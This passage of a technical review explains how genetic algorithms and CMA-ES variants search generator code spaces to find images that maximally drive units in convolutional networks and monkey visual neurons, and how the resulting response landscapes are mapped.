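where y_min is the lowest activation in the round, σ_y is the standard deviation and s sets how strongly the algorithm favours good codes. With their default of s = 2, a code one standard deviation above average was about 7.4 times as likely to be picked as an average one, compared with 1.65 times in the monkey experiments. Each parent contributed half of the child's numbers, and half of those numbers then received a random shift with a standard deviation of 0.5.

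Xiao and Kreiman varied these settings one at a time on 40 other units and found that a wide range of values worked. Even very high values of s, which make the algorithm choose almost only the best codes, barely hurt the results. The proportion taken from each parent also had little effect, which suggests that recombination isn't essential. But the search failed without selection, without mutation, or with only one code per round.

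To compare units whose activations differ in scale, Xiao and Kreiman divided each result by the unit's highest activation for any ImageNet photograph:

relative activation = f(optimised image) / (highest f for any of the 1,431,167 ImageNet images).

A value above 1 means that the image beats every photograph in the collection, and they call such an image a "super stimulus".

The first fc8 unit, which detects goldfish, illustrates the measure. Among 10,000 photographs drawn at random, the highest activation was 30.67, for a photograph of a goldfish. The highest in the whole collection was 40.55, also for a goldfish, so the random sample reached a relative activation of 0.76. The search started from noise, levelled off after about 300 rounds and produced an image with an activation of 72.42, a relative activation of 1.79. It tested 10,000 images, as many as the random sample contained and less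 than one per cent of the number in the whole collection.

Showing more photographs would have been a slow way to match the activations that the generated images produced, because the highest activation in a random sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the sample's size. Each tenfold increase in size added about the same amount. In fc8, samples drawn from only ten categories gave lower maximum activations than samples drawn from all of ImageNet. This matters for experiments on animals, which often use pictures from a few categories.

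In 26 of the 28 layers, the optimised images drove units significantly more strongly than both the best of 10,000 random photographs and the best photograph in ImageNet. In the early layers of Inception-v3 (p = 0.2) and Inception-ResNet-v2 (p = 0.09), they did not significantly beat even the best of the random photographs. These tests compare groups of 100 units, so the search may still have helped some units in those two layers. It also did not produce a super stimulus for every unit in the other 26.

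Late layers generally had higher relative activations than early and output layers. This may be partly because the measure depends on how strongly the best photograph activates the unit. An early unit responds to a small patch, and more than a million photographs probably include some patches close to its optimum. Training raised each output unit's activation for photographs of its own category. Units in between respond to larger patches and have no assigned category, which may leave more room for a synthetic image to improve on the photographs.

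A high relative activation also doesn't mean that the image contains a better version of the object. The optimised image for the loudspeaker unit has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but doesn't depict a realistic one. Tsai and Cox had held the energy of their images constant, but these searches did not, so stronger contrast or colour could account for some of the advantage over photographs.

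### Starting points

All these searches began with the same 20 random codes. When Xiao and Kreiman repeated the searches from ten other random sets, the final activation was no higher or lower on average, and its standard deviation was less than 10 per cent. The optimised images differed in their pixels but had similar colours and shapes.

Ponce and colleagues measured this similarity for the units that detect goldfish, ambulances and loudspeakers in CaffeNet and ResNet-101. They tested whether a threshold on the distance between two images could identify pairs that came from the same unit. Among the measures they tried, the distance between the images' activations in CaffeNet's fc8 layer separated the pairs best. This result is partly circular for the CaffeNet units, because fc8 contains the units that the searches had maximised. The result for ResNet-101 is more informative, although its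 units detect the same three categories.

Xiao and Kreiman also started searches from photographs. For each unit, they took the 20 photographs that activated it most, 20 from the middle of the ranking and the 20 that activated it least. The search needs codes, so they converted the photographs in two ways. They either adjusted a code until the generator's image matched the photograph's pixels as closely as possible, or passed the photograph through CaffeNet and used its fc6 activations, the kind of code the generator had learned to invert.

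They then fitted a line to the final relative activation across the worst, middle and best starts. The table gives the line's rise from the worst start to the best, which is twice the slope they reported.

| CaffeNet layer | Codes fitted to the pixels | Codes taken from fc6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| conv2 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| conv4 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| fc6 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| fc8 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The differences were significant in the higher layers but not in conv2. Only excellent photographs helped, since starting from the middle or worst ones gave about the same result as starting from random codes. An experimenter recording from a neuron would rarely have photographs that good, so Xiao and Kreiman consider random codes a reasonable choice. The two kinds of code probably differ because matching pixels blurs the picture, which may lose the details that made the photograph effective.

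A gain of 0.71 in fc8 equals 71 per cent of the activation for the best photograph in ImageNet, though Xiao and Kreiman call the improvement slight. The searches from ten random starts reached similar activations, but a better start could lead to a much higher one with the same budget, so repeated searches that agree may all have stopped well short of the maximum.

The searches may have stopped short because they got stuck on lower peaks or because they ran out of images. Xiao and Kreiman (2019) argue against the first explanation, because searches from poor photographs improved at least as much as searches from good ones. They accept that 10,000 images may not be enough to reach the global maximum, especially in later layers, where units are probably more selective. But the goldfish search had already levelled off with 4,000 images left, so a somewhat larger budget might not have added much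 for that unit.

### Between two optimised images

If two searches on one unit end with different images of similar strength, the unit may be insensitive to the differences between them. To find out what lies in between, Xiao and Kreiman took the codes z₁ and z₂ of two such images and followed the straight line

z(t) = (1 − t) · z₁ + t · z₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

The generator turned points along this line into images, and the unit's activation for each image gave a profile of the landscape. The units tested were in conv2, conv4, fc6 and fc8. Images between the ends of the line activated the units much more strongly than most ImageNet photographs did, but activation dipped towards the midpoint, particularly in fc6 and fc8.

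Xiao and Kreiman give two possible explanations for the dip. The unit may have separate sets of strong stimuli with weaker images between them. Or the strong stimuli may form a single connected but curved set, so that a straight line between two of its members passes outside the set, as a line between the tips of a crescent does.

Two toy units show how different landscapes can produce the same kind of dip. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular patterns of length 1. A quadrature pair, √((w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²), has an activation of 1 for both patterns. Its activation falls to 0.71 at the midpoint of the straight line between them, 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂, but stays at 1 along the circular arc from one pattern to the other. The second unit returns the larger of w₁ · x and w₂ · x. It also has an activation of 1 for both patterns, and it dips to 0.5 at the midpoint. For this unit, every path from w₁ to w₂ among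 images of length 1 has a dip, because it must cross a point where the two products are equal, and there neither can exceed 0.71.

The quadrature pair's response dips because the midpoint image has a smaller norm than the images at either end. Something similar may happen in code space, where the midpoint of two equally long codes that point in different directions is closer to zero than either code. But that should affect every layer, so it doesn't readily explain why the dip was clearest in fc6 and fc8. Finding a curved path along which the activation stays high would support the idea of a single curved set, though a failed search would prove little because there are so many possible paths.

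### Other generators

DeePSiM is a family of eight generators, each of which inverts a different layer of AlexNet. Xiao and Kreiman tested all of them, along with a search that set the pixels directly. They reported in 2019 that generators built on conv4 or higher layers mostly worked about equally well, and produced images that activated units more strongly than those from generators built on early layers. The generator didn't have to invert the layer that contained the unit, or even a layer of the same network.

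The search over pixels did badly except on conv2 units, where nearly every generator worked equally well. These units respond to small patches, so the result is consistent with Tsai and Cox's success with patches of 11 and 21 pixels.

The generator built on fc8 did worse than those built on fc6 and fc7, even though its code is smaller, at 1,000 numbers, so a smaller code is not enough to make the search work better. Xiao and Kreiman suspect that fc8 is too specialized for classification to serve as a general description of images.

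They also trained the fc6 generator on pictures of scenes and found that it worked about as well as the original on both CaffeNet and PlacesCNN. The search therefore doesn't depend on the generator and the unit having learned from the same pictures. But all these generators use features from convolutional networks, and in 2019 Xiao and Kreiman suggested that this might make them unusually well suited to searching such networks. They proposed trying BigGAN, which does not invert a classifier's features. Wang and Ponce later tried it, and their searches reached higher activations with DeePSiM than with BigGAN in every layer they tested. DeePSiM also reconstructed random photographs more faithfully.

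The generator also has a visible flaw, a patch with a stereotyped shape that appears to the right of centre in some of its images. It turned up in some searches on artificial units as well as on neurons. Ponce and colleagues attribute it to "mode collapse", a common fault in which a generator repeats the same output in different contexts. Such a patch gives no information about the unit, so not everything in an optimised image is there because it raises the activation.

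### Recovering a known image

For most units, nobody knows the best image, so we can't check whether a search has found it. Ponce and colleagues therefore constructed artificial "neurons" that each had a single best image, a target picture they chose. The score rose as a test image got closer to the target, with distance measured either between pixels or between activations in pool5, the pooling layer after CaffeNet's last convolutional layer. The targets included a drawn three-dimensional shape, a monkey's face, a Monet painting, a photograph of Neptune and a jar from a museum collection.

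They first confirmed that the generator could approximate each target from a directly computed code. The genetic algorithm then searched for such a code using only the scores, and produced images similar to the targets. In their own version of the test, Xiao and Kreiman showed that 10,000 images were enough, though they could still see some differences by eye. These differences are partly due to the scores, since minimising pixel error favours smooth images and pool5 discards some information about position.

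The test shows that the generator can make many kinds of picture and that a search can reach them. It doesn't show that a search will find the best image for a real unit, because every step towards the target raised the test's score, however far away the search began. A real unit can give no response over large regions of image space, or its response can have several peaks.

Xiao and Kreiman also tested units with more realistic tuning. They used two filters from AlexNet's first layer to build units that were excited by a pattern in a central circle and suppressed by the pattern in a ring around it. The search produced images confined to an area that matched the size of the circle. Another unit responded best to a horizontal pattern in the centre and a vertical one in the surround, and the search recovered that combination.

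### Three search algorithms, with and without noise

Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two other ways to choose the next codes. One of them, finite-difference gradient descent, keeps a single current code and tests two versions of it, one with a random shift added and one with the same shift subtracted. The code should move toward the version that scores higher. Combining many such pairs gives an estimate of the slope without testing all 4,096 directions separately.

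Natural evolution strategies (NES) also tests matching pairs, but it draws them from a Gaussian cloud and adjusts the cloud's width as well as its centre. The version in this test used one width for all directions, so unlike CMA-ES it could not stretch the cloud. When Xiao and Kreiman gave each number in the code its own width, the results were much worse, presumably because the scores contained too little information to set all the widths.

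Without noise, the genetic algorithm was significantly better than both alternatives in CaffeNet's conv2 and conv4 layers, but significantly worse than both in CaffeNet's fc6 and fc8 layers and Inception-ResNet-v2's output layer. The comparison did not include CMA-ES, which later outperformed the genetic algorithm.

To imitate the variability of neurons, Xiao and Kreiman drew the number of "spikes" for each showing of a stimulus from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with the unit's activation as its mean. They scaled the activations so that a good stimulus, the expected best of 2,500 random photographs, gave about 20 spikes, the number a neuron firing 100 times a second would produce in 200 milliseconds. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so responses to such a stimulus vary by about 4.5 spikes, or 22 per cent.

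With this noise, the genetic algorithm was at least as good as the alternatives in all five layers. NES did about as well in fc8 and in the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2 but was worse in the other three. Finite differences did worse in every layer and often failed to find good stimuli. It relies on small differences between responses, which noise easily hides. For example, if two images give averages of 20.5 and 19.5 spikes, showing each one once puts them in the wrong order about four times in ten. Showing each image three times and averaging the responses helped finite differences but not the other algorithms, which did better when the same number of presentations was used to test more images.

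With this noise, the genetic algorithm no longer significantly beat random photographs in fc8 (p = 0.19). It still did in the other four layers, and in conv4 and fc6 its images also drove units significantly more strongly than the best photograph in ImageNet. Xiao and Kreiman then lowered the response scale so that a good stimulus evoked only 5 spikes, for which the standard deviation is 45 per cent of the average. At that level, responses to two showings of the same images had a correlation of just 0.08, but the search still found super stimuli for around half of the units in every layer they tested except fc8.

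In monkeys, the average response to an image often changes during an experiment, whereas a Poisson model assumes that it stays the same. Ponce and colleagues showed a fixed set of reference images alongside the synthetic ones in 46 experiments on the inferotemporal cortex, and the average response to the reference images changed significantly in 15 of them. The search still raised the response to the synthetic images significantly in 45 of the 46. The strongest responses to synthetic and reference images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic images produced the stronger response in 24 of those. This comparison is less demanding than the one for artificial units, because the largest reference set contained 2,550 images rather than more than 1.4 million.

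Xiao and Kreiman warn that finding an optimal stimulus, or even a varied set of them, does not fully characterise a neuron. The best image reflects the features a neuron is tuned to, the changes it tolerates and the effect of context, but it doesn't separate them. For instance, we can't tell from the goldfish unit's score of 72.42 how much of the activation comes from colour and how much from shape, or whether the same pattern would work elsewhere in the picture. They recommend treating the image as a source of hypotheses for further experiments. They also suggest analysing the thousands of weaker images tested during each search, because these cover the whole range of the unit's responses and may reveal more about its tuning than the best image alone.

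## Which search algorithm works best, and what path it takes

XDream's tests compared the genetic algorithm with two alternatives, neither of them CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce (2022) ran a much wider comparison in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*. They kept the DeePSiM generator and changed only the algorithm that chooses the next codes. They limited each search to 3,000 images because an experiment on a monkey's neuron usually allows 1,000 to 3,000 presentations, which take 20 to 40 minutes.

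### Twelve optimisers on the same units

In the first round, Wang and Ponce tested twelve gradient-free optimisers from the public software library Nevergrad, all with default settings, on units from five layers of AlexNet and five layers of a robust ResNet50. The robust ResNet50 was trained on adversarially perturbed images so that small changes to an image alter its output less. They chose it because its responses resemble the brain's relatively well, and because odd patterns from the generator are less likely to inflate its activations.

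To add noise, the program multiplied each activation r by a random factor:

noisy score = max(0, (1 + αε) · r),

where ε is a Gaussian number with standard deviation 1 and the noise level α is 0, 0.2 or 0.5. At α = 0.5, a unit with a true activation of 10 returns a score between 5 and 15 about two times in three.

Activations have no natural upper limit, so Wang and Ponce divided each result by the highest value that any algorithm had reached for the same unit. On this scale, CMA-ES averaged 0.699 and its variant DiagonalCMA averaged 0.677. The next best, a related method called SQPCMA, reached only 0.352. Random search, which draws codes from a Gaussian distribution and keeps the best, scored 0.139, and particle swarm optimisation did no better. RescaledCMA also belongs to the CMA-ES family, but it scored only 0.159 with default settings.

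A score of 1 on this scale means the best value found, and the true maximum is unknown. If every search on a unit reached only half of the unit's maximum activation, the best of them would still score 1. The divisor also changes whenever a new algorithm finds a stronger image, so scores from different rounds aren't comparable. We also can't tell from the scores how these images compare with photographs, because the divisor comes from the searches and not from ImageNet. Gradient ascent could have supplied an independent reference in these networks, but the benchmark included only gradient-free methods.

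In this round the program recorded only noisy scores, so a large draw of the noise ε could give a weak image a high score. The largest of 3,000 draws is typically about 3.5, which at α = 0.5 would multiply an activation by 2.75. This probably explains why the CMA-ES score for AlexNet's conv2 units rose from 0.592 without noise to 0.792 at the highest noise level. Wang and Ponce expected the ranking of the algorithms to stay the same, but these figures don't measure how much noise harms a search.

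### CMA-ES against the genetic algorithm

In the second round, Wang and Ponce scored each search by the true activation of its images. They compared three versions of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm that Ponce and colleagues had used on monkeys. The original version repeatedly decomposes a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and a search took 97 seconds on average. CholeskyCMA stores a factor of this matrix and updates the factor directly. In this test it did so once every ten batches, which cut the time to 42 seconds. DiagonalCMA, which quickly learns a separate width for each number in the code, took 7 seconds, and the genetic algorithm took 17 seconds.

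Each algorithm ran on ten units in each AlexNet layer from conv2 to fc8, with five repeats at each noise level, for a total of 1,050 searches. A search consisted of 75 batches of 40 images. The table gives average scores for four of the seven layers.

| Layer | Noise α | Genetic algorithm | CholeskyCMA | Original CMA-ES | DiagonalCMA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| conv2 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.838 | 0.770 | 0.823 |
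| conv2 | 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.565 | 0.545 | 0.633 |
| conv5 | 0 | 0.372 | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.760 |
| conv5 | 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.456 | 0.429 | 0.464 |
| fc6 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.571 | 0.577 | 0.519 |
| fc6 | 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.309 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| fc8 | 0 | 0.308 | 0.703 | 0.733 | 0.600 |
| fc8 | 0.5 | 0.228 | 0.328 | 0.319 | 0.324 |

Over all layers and noise levels, CMA-ES reached 166.7 per cent of the genetic algorithm's score. The layer averages show that this figure is for the Cholesky version. The original version reached about 164 per cent and DiagonalCMA about 169 per cent, and the three did not differ significantly overall. CholeskyCMA's lead shrank with noise, from 196.2 per cent of the genetic algorithm's score without noise to 151.9 per cent at α = 0.2 and 146.4 per cent at α = 0.5. Its lead was also larger in deep layers. Without noise, it scored 1.6 times as high as the genetic algorithm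 in conv2 and 2.3 times as high in fc8.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because Wang and Ponce tuned CholeskyCMA's starting width and update frequency for this task but ran the genetic algorithm with its published settings. Those settings produce small mutations. On average, 1,024 of a child's 4,096 numbers receive a shift with a standard deviation of 0.75, so a typical mutation has a length of √1,024 × 0.75 = 24. CholeskyCMA began with σ = 3.0, which puts a typical candidate √4,096 × 3 = 192 away from the centre. Recombination also moves the genetic algorithm's children, but larger mutations might have closed part of the gap.

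Wang and Ponce then tested CholeskyCMA and the genetic algorithm on neurons in the visual cortex of two monkeys. They interleaved the two sets of images so that any drift in the recording would affect both. They excluded two of the 14 experiments because neither algorithm significantly raised the firing rate. In the other 12, they divided the neuron's average response to each algorithm's final batch by the highest batch average that CholeskyCMA had reached on the same neuron. The ratio was 0.908 for CholeskyCMA, 44 per cent higher than the genetic algorithm's 0.628 (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁵).

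That is close to the 46 per cent lead on the noisiest artificial units, although the monkey figure compares batch averages and the artificial-unit figure compares the best single images. The recordings confirm the ranking on responses with real noise, which no one had designed to suit either algorithm.

### What "locally near-optimal" covered

Two years earlier, Xiao and Kreiman had concluded that XDream's performance was "locally near-optimal", because changing the generator, the search algorithm or the settings made little difference. They had found the default settings by changing one setting at a time on 12 output-layer units and keeping whatever worked best. Because this procedure stops when no single change helps, it can't rule out a better combination of settings or a better algorithm.

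The studies also gave their searches different budgets. XDream tested 10,000 images, and its search on the goldfish unit levelled off only after about 6,000, twice Wang and Ponce's budget. The 2022 benchmark therefore favours algorithms that improve quickly, and the genetic algorithm might have caught up with more images. XDream also used a slightly different version of the genetic algorithm, which favours strong codes far more heavily when selecting parents. Wang and Ponce did not test that version.

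The two studies also modeled noise differently. XDream's simulated spike counts were proportionally noisier for weak responses than for strong ones. In Wang and Ponce's model, weak and strong responses vary by the same percentage, so a search that starts from images evoking weak responses has more reliable scores to follow than it would in XDream.

Natural evolution strategies, sampling from a round cloud of adjustable width, was the most similar to CMA-ES of the methods Xiao and Kreiman compared with XDream's genetic algorithm. It beat the genetic algorithm in fc6 and fc8 without noise, so the two studies agree about deep units under that condition. They differ about early layers and noisy units, where this method lost to or tied with the genetic algorithm in Xiao and Kreiman's tests, while CMA-ES won in Wang and Ponce's. With 3,000 images, the genetic algorithm used on monkeys clearly performed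 well below the best available method. Xiao and Kreiman's conclusion still holds for the changes they tried, but they didn't test CMA-ES.

### Why the cloud stays round

In these searches the covariance matrix, which is meant to stretch the cloud, hardly changed. One update replaced 20 per cent of it in the worked example on the two-pixel unit, but the formulas that Hansen gives lead to far lower rates in 4,096 dimensions:

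c₁ = 2 / ((n + 1.3)² + μ)

c_μ = 2(μ − 2 + 1/μ) / ((n + 2)² + μ)

Here c₁ is the share that comes from the evolution path, c_μ is the share from the best candidates' steps, n is the number of dimensions, and μ is the effective number of candidates in the weighted average. With the usual weights and batches of 40, μ is about 11.3, so at n = 4,096, c₁ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and c_μ is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Together, the 75 updates replace less than 0.01 per cent of the matrix.

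The rates are this low because a few dozen candidates give too little information to estimate the matrix's millions of entries quickly, and higher rates would mostly fill it with noise. These are still the standard values. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) describes a software framework with more than 14 million variants of the algorithm, and the basic version uses Hansen's constants. The framework also lets users switch off matrix adaptation.

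Wang and Ponce measured the final shape of the cloud by its condition number, the ratio of its largest variance to its smallest, which is 1 for a perfectly round cloud. It was about 1.0002 for CholeskyCMA and 1.0027 for the original version. For DiagonalCMA it was 1.125, so the cloud was only 6 per cent wider in its widest direction than in its narrowest.

DiagonalCMA changes faster because its designers, Akimoto and Hansen, raised the learning rates in *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019). It has only 4,096 separate widths to learn, and their formula gives a rate of about 1/2,050 per batch, roughly 4,000 times c₁. The faster rate helped in early layers but not in deep ones. In fc8 without noise, DiagonalCMA scored 0.600, compared with 0.733 for the original version. Wang and Ponce suggest that deep units depend on many combinations of code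 entries, which a separate width for each entry can't capture.

The advantage of CMA-ES over the genetic algorithm therefore did not come from adapting the covariance matrix. Without that adaptation, the algorithm moves a round cloud of candidates towards a weighted average of the best ones and adjusts the cloud's overall width.

### A path that resembles a random walk

To see how the cloud travels, Wang and Ponce recorded its centre after each batch, which gave 75 points in code space. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component held more than 60 per cent of the variance, and the top five held close to 90 per cent. Along the k-th component, the centre followed a cosine wave,

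A · cos(kπt/T),

where t is the batch number and T is the total. The path therefore looks as though it stays within a few meaningful directions and swings through them in a regular way. But searches driven by pure noise, with no unit to guide them, produced the same waves and nearly the same variances. So did 264 searches on neurons in monkeys.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) had already explained the pattern in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, while studying how a network's weights move during training. Independent random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. A small version of such a walk takes three perpendicular steps of length 1 and visits (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). It goes equally far in each direction, yet its first principal component holds 68 per cent of the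 variance and the others hold 20 and 12 per cent. The first component runs diagonally, so every step moves the point forward along it.

For long walks, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the share of the k-th component:

share = 6 / (π²k²).

This gives 61, 15, 7, 4 and 2 per cent for the first five components, or 89 per cent together. The analysis depends only on the distances between points on the path, and these are nearly the same for every random walk in so many dimensions. The figure of 90 per cent is therefore no evidence of how many features a unit responds to.

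The distance travelled also fits a random walk. In the small example, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 1, 1.41 and 1.73 after one, two and three steps. Wang and Ponce found the same growth in the length of the centre's code. With σ at about 2.4, averaging the best 20 of 40 random candidates moves the centre by about 46 per batch. After 75 batches, a random walk would be about 46 × √75 ≈ 400 from the start. The measured code length was 395 for searches guided by units and 391 for those driven by noise.

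A successful search thus travels hardly any further than an aimless one. The difference is a small bias in direction that builds up over the batches, so Wang and Ponce call the path a guided random walk. The bias also differs between units. When Wang and Ponce pooled the end directions of all 1,050 searches, the top 100 components explained only 18.9 per cent of the variance, although five were enough for any single path.

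### The directions that change the image

The guidance can only come from changes that the unit detects, and many changes to the code barely alter the picture. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured this with the generator's metric tensor, a matrix H that converts a small change in the code into a change in the image. If δ is a small shift away from the code z, then

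(distance between the two images)² ≈ δᵀ H(z) δ.

They measured the distance between images by comparing the activations the images produce in the early layers of a trained network, which roughly matches human judgements of similarity. The eigenvectors of H are independent directions in code space, and each eigenvalue is the squared rate at which the image changes along its direction. For example, suppose a code has two numbers and H is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01. Shifting the first number by 0.1 changes the image by 1, while shifting the second by the same amount changes it by only 0.01.

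DeePSiM's code space is almost as lopsided. Of its 4,096 directions, 297 account for 99 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues, and 848 account for 99.999 per cent. The directions that matter are much the same throughout the space. When Wang and Ponce applied the eigenvectors from one code to the metric at another, the logarithms of the resulting rates correlated at 0.984 on average with the logarithms of the second metric's own eigenvalues. They could therefore average H over many codes and use a single set of directions for the whole space.

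An experimenter who randomly changes a code wouldn't notice any of this. A random direction contains a little of every eigenvector, so nearly all random directions change the image at about the same average rate.

In 2022, Wang and Ponce projected the final codes of their searches onto these directions. Among the leading 800, the searches travelled further along those that change the image faster, with a correlation of 0.738 between the average distance travelled and the logarithm of the eigenvalue. In the other 3,296 directions, the image hardly changes, so the scores cannot guide the search and its centre drifts. Cut-offs between 600 and 1,000 gave similar results.

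The evidence from monkeys is weaker. The correlation was 0.319, but noise-driven searches that started from the same codes gave 0.198 to 0.223. Those starting codes came from pictures of textures, and part of the alignment was evidently present before any neuron had responded.

The metric tensor can also give the cloud a useful shape before the search starts. In their 2021 study, Wang and Ponce built the covariance matrix from H, with smaller steps along directions that change the image quickly, and searched only the leading directions. On AlexNet units, they cut DeePSiM's space from 4,096 dimensions to 500 without lowering the maximum activation. In BigGAN's space, searches that started with this cloud consistently reached higher activations than ordinary CMA-ES. A stretched cloud can therefore help, even though a search with so few images can't learn the right shape. Computing H requires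 the generator's gradients but not the unit's, so the method still works on a neuron.

### SphereCMA

A search also needs to make smaller changes to the image as it approaches a peak. The decrease in the width σ explains only part of this reduction. σ fell from 3.0 to about 2.3 in the first 25 batches and then stayed level, but the images within a batch kept becoming more alike until the end. This happened because multiplying a code for the DeePSiM generator by a constant mainly changes the image's contrast, so the angle between two codes predicts the visible difference between their images better than the distance does.

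A cloud of candidates with constant width covers a smaller angle as its centre moves away from the origin. At the start, the centre is at the origin and two random candidates are about 90 degrees apart. At the end, the centre is about 395 from the origin and the candidates lie 2.31 × √4,096 ≈ 148 from the centre. The cosine of the angle between two of them is 395² / (395² + 148²) = 0.88, which gives 29 degrees. Wang and Ponce measured an average of 0.50 radians, also 29 degrees. *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, the project's web page, describes this automatic narrowing as crucial to good performance.

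SphereCMA builds the narrowing in deliberately. It has no covariance matrix, despite its name, and keeps every code at a length of 300, so contrast is high from the start. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a batch of codes of length 300 in random directions, and take one of them as the centre.
2. Show the images to the unit and rank them by activation.
3. Average the codes in the better half, with weights that fall from about 17 per cent for the best of 20 to 0.1 per cent for the last, and rescale the average to length 300.
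4. Move the centre along the sphere towards this average and half as far again beyond it. If the average is 20 degrees away, the centre moves 30 degrees.
5. Place the new candidates at a fixed angle from the centre in random directions, as on Tsai and Cox's rings, and add the centre itself to the batch.
6. Reduce the angle according to a preset schedule and return to step 2.

Wang and Ponce also argue for a sphere on the grounds that image generators learn from Gaussian codes, which in many dimensions all have nearly the same length. This argument fits DeePSiM poorly because its training codes were AlexNet activations, and Gaussian codes with a standard deviation of 1 would have a length of about 64, not 300. The near-linear effect of code length on contrast is a better reason, but it doesn't apply to BigGAN, where rescaling a code also changes the picture's content.

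They tested two schedules for the angle, one exponential and one based on an inverse function, after tuning the settings of both. The next table shows the scores averaged over all seven AlexNet layers.

| Algorithm | No noise | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Original CMA-ES | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| CholeskyCMA | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| DiagonalCMA | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
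| SphereCMA, exponential schedule | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| SphereCMA, inverse schedule | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Without noise, SphereCMA with the exponential schedule beat every version of CMA-ES and led in all seven layers. This supports the view that a search in this space needs no covariance matrix. The schedule matters a good deal, since most of the advantage disappeared with the inverse one. Even the score of 0.86 means that a typical search stopped 14 per cent below the best value found for its unit, so a single search of 3,000 images often misses activations that another one reaches.

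SphereCMA's advantage disappeared under noise. It still scored about 7 per cent higher than CholeskyCMA averaged over all conditions, but almost entirely because of the noise-free searches. At α = 0.2 it did not differ significantly from any version of CMA-ES, and at α = 0.5 it was significantly worse than DiagonalCMA. Wang and Ponce do not identify the cause. One possibility is the preset schedule, which narrows the search at the same pace even if noise has kept its centre from reaching a good region. Noise is unavoidable in recordings from neurons, so these results give no reason to prefer SphereCMA to earlier versions of CMA-ES for that work.

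## Mapping the shape of the landscape around and between peaks

A better search algorithm finds higher points in a unit's landscape, but it doesn't show whether a high point is the tip of a narrow spike, part of a long ridge or one hill among many. Tsai and Cox followed only two paths away from each optimised image. Two later studies by Wang and Ponce (both 2022) mapped whole patches of the landscape, for both network units and monkey neurons. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* measured responses on a grid of images around a peak. (The ventral stream is the brain's pathway for recognising objects.) *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* analysed the contour lines of such maps, then sampled the landscape well beyond the mapped patches.

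### Level sets

A level set contains all the images that give a unit the same activation. For images from a generator G, the level set at activation c is

Ω_c = {G(z) : f(G(z)) = c}.

On a two-dimensional map, a level set is a contour line, such as the line joining all points 500 metres above sea level. In a space of d dimensions, it is normally a surface of d − 1 dimensions, so a level set in DeePSiM's 4,096-dimensional code space has 4,095 dimensions.

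The number and kind of contours on a map change at certain heights. Suppose a map has two hills, of heights 10 and 7, with a pass between them at height 4, and the lower slopes reach the edge of the map at height 2. The contour at height 8 is a single loop around the higher hill. At height 6 there are two loops, one around each hill. At height 3, below the pass, a single loop surrounds both hills. At height 1 the contour runs off the map and forms open lines instead of loops.

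Someone who saw only these four contours could work out much of the terrain using Morse theory, which relates the shape of a surface to its peaks, pits and saddles (passes). Away from the edge, the contours at two heights have the same topology, meaning the same number and kind of pieces, unless there is a peak, pit or saddle at a height between them. The change between heights 8 and 6 therefore requires one of these, here the second peak, and the change between 6 and 3 comes from the saddle. The number of pieces alone doesn't distinguish a second hill from a pit, because contours loop around pits as well as hills.

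### Two-dimensional maps

Wang (2023), in *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the mapping procedure in full. A CMA-ES search through DeePSiM first finds a strong image. The program then computes the principal components of the search path. The first component points roughly towards the optimised image and becomes the centre of a hemisphere in code space, while the second and third supply two directions in which to move away. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are these components, scaled to length 1, and R is the length of the codes at the end of the search, the code at longitude θ and latitude φ is

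z(θ, φ) = R · (cos θ cos φ · v₁ + sin θ cos φ · v₂ + sin φ · v₃).

Every code has the same length, so the contrast stays roughly constant. Both angles run from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 18, which makes an 11-by-11 grid. The 11 points at each pole coincide, so the 121 grid points produce 101 different images. For network units, the program resized the images to fit the receptive field.

The second and third components may have no particular relevance to the unit's response, since even a random walk produces such components. In ten monkey experiments, Wang also tried components 49 and 50 and pairs of random directions, and obtained comparable maps.

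Wang and Ponce analysed each map by drawing contours at 21 evenly spaced heights between its minimum and maximum and counting the loops and lines at each height. Their loop index is the number of the lowest level, counting down from the peak, at which the contour is still a single loop. In the two-hill example, the levels are half a unit apart. The second hill appears at height 7, so the index is 16, the number of the level at height 7.5. Without the second hill, the single loop would last down to height 2.5, and the index would be 6. A low index means that the peak stands alone over most of its height.

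### How the maps change with depth

The loop index fell with depth across ten layers of a robust ResNet50 (rank correlation −0.589). In monkeys, it fell from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, through V4 to the posterior inferotemporal cortex (correlation −0.565 over 90 maps). Early units and neurons more often had irregular maps with several peaks, while late ones more often had a single, isolated peak.

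Wang and Ponce report 38,012 network units, one for every channel in the ten layers. But those layers have only 9,512 channels, and the correlation's 9,502 degrees of freedom also imply about 9,500 units. Since 38,012 is exactly four times 9,503, it may count four maps per unit. With either number, chance can't plausibly explain a correlation this strong.

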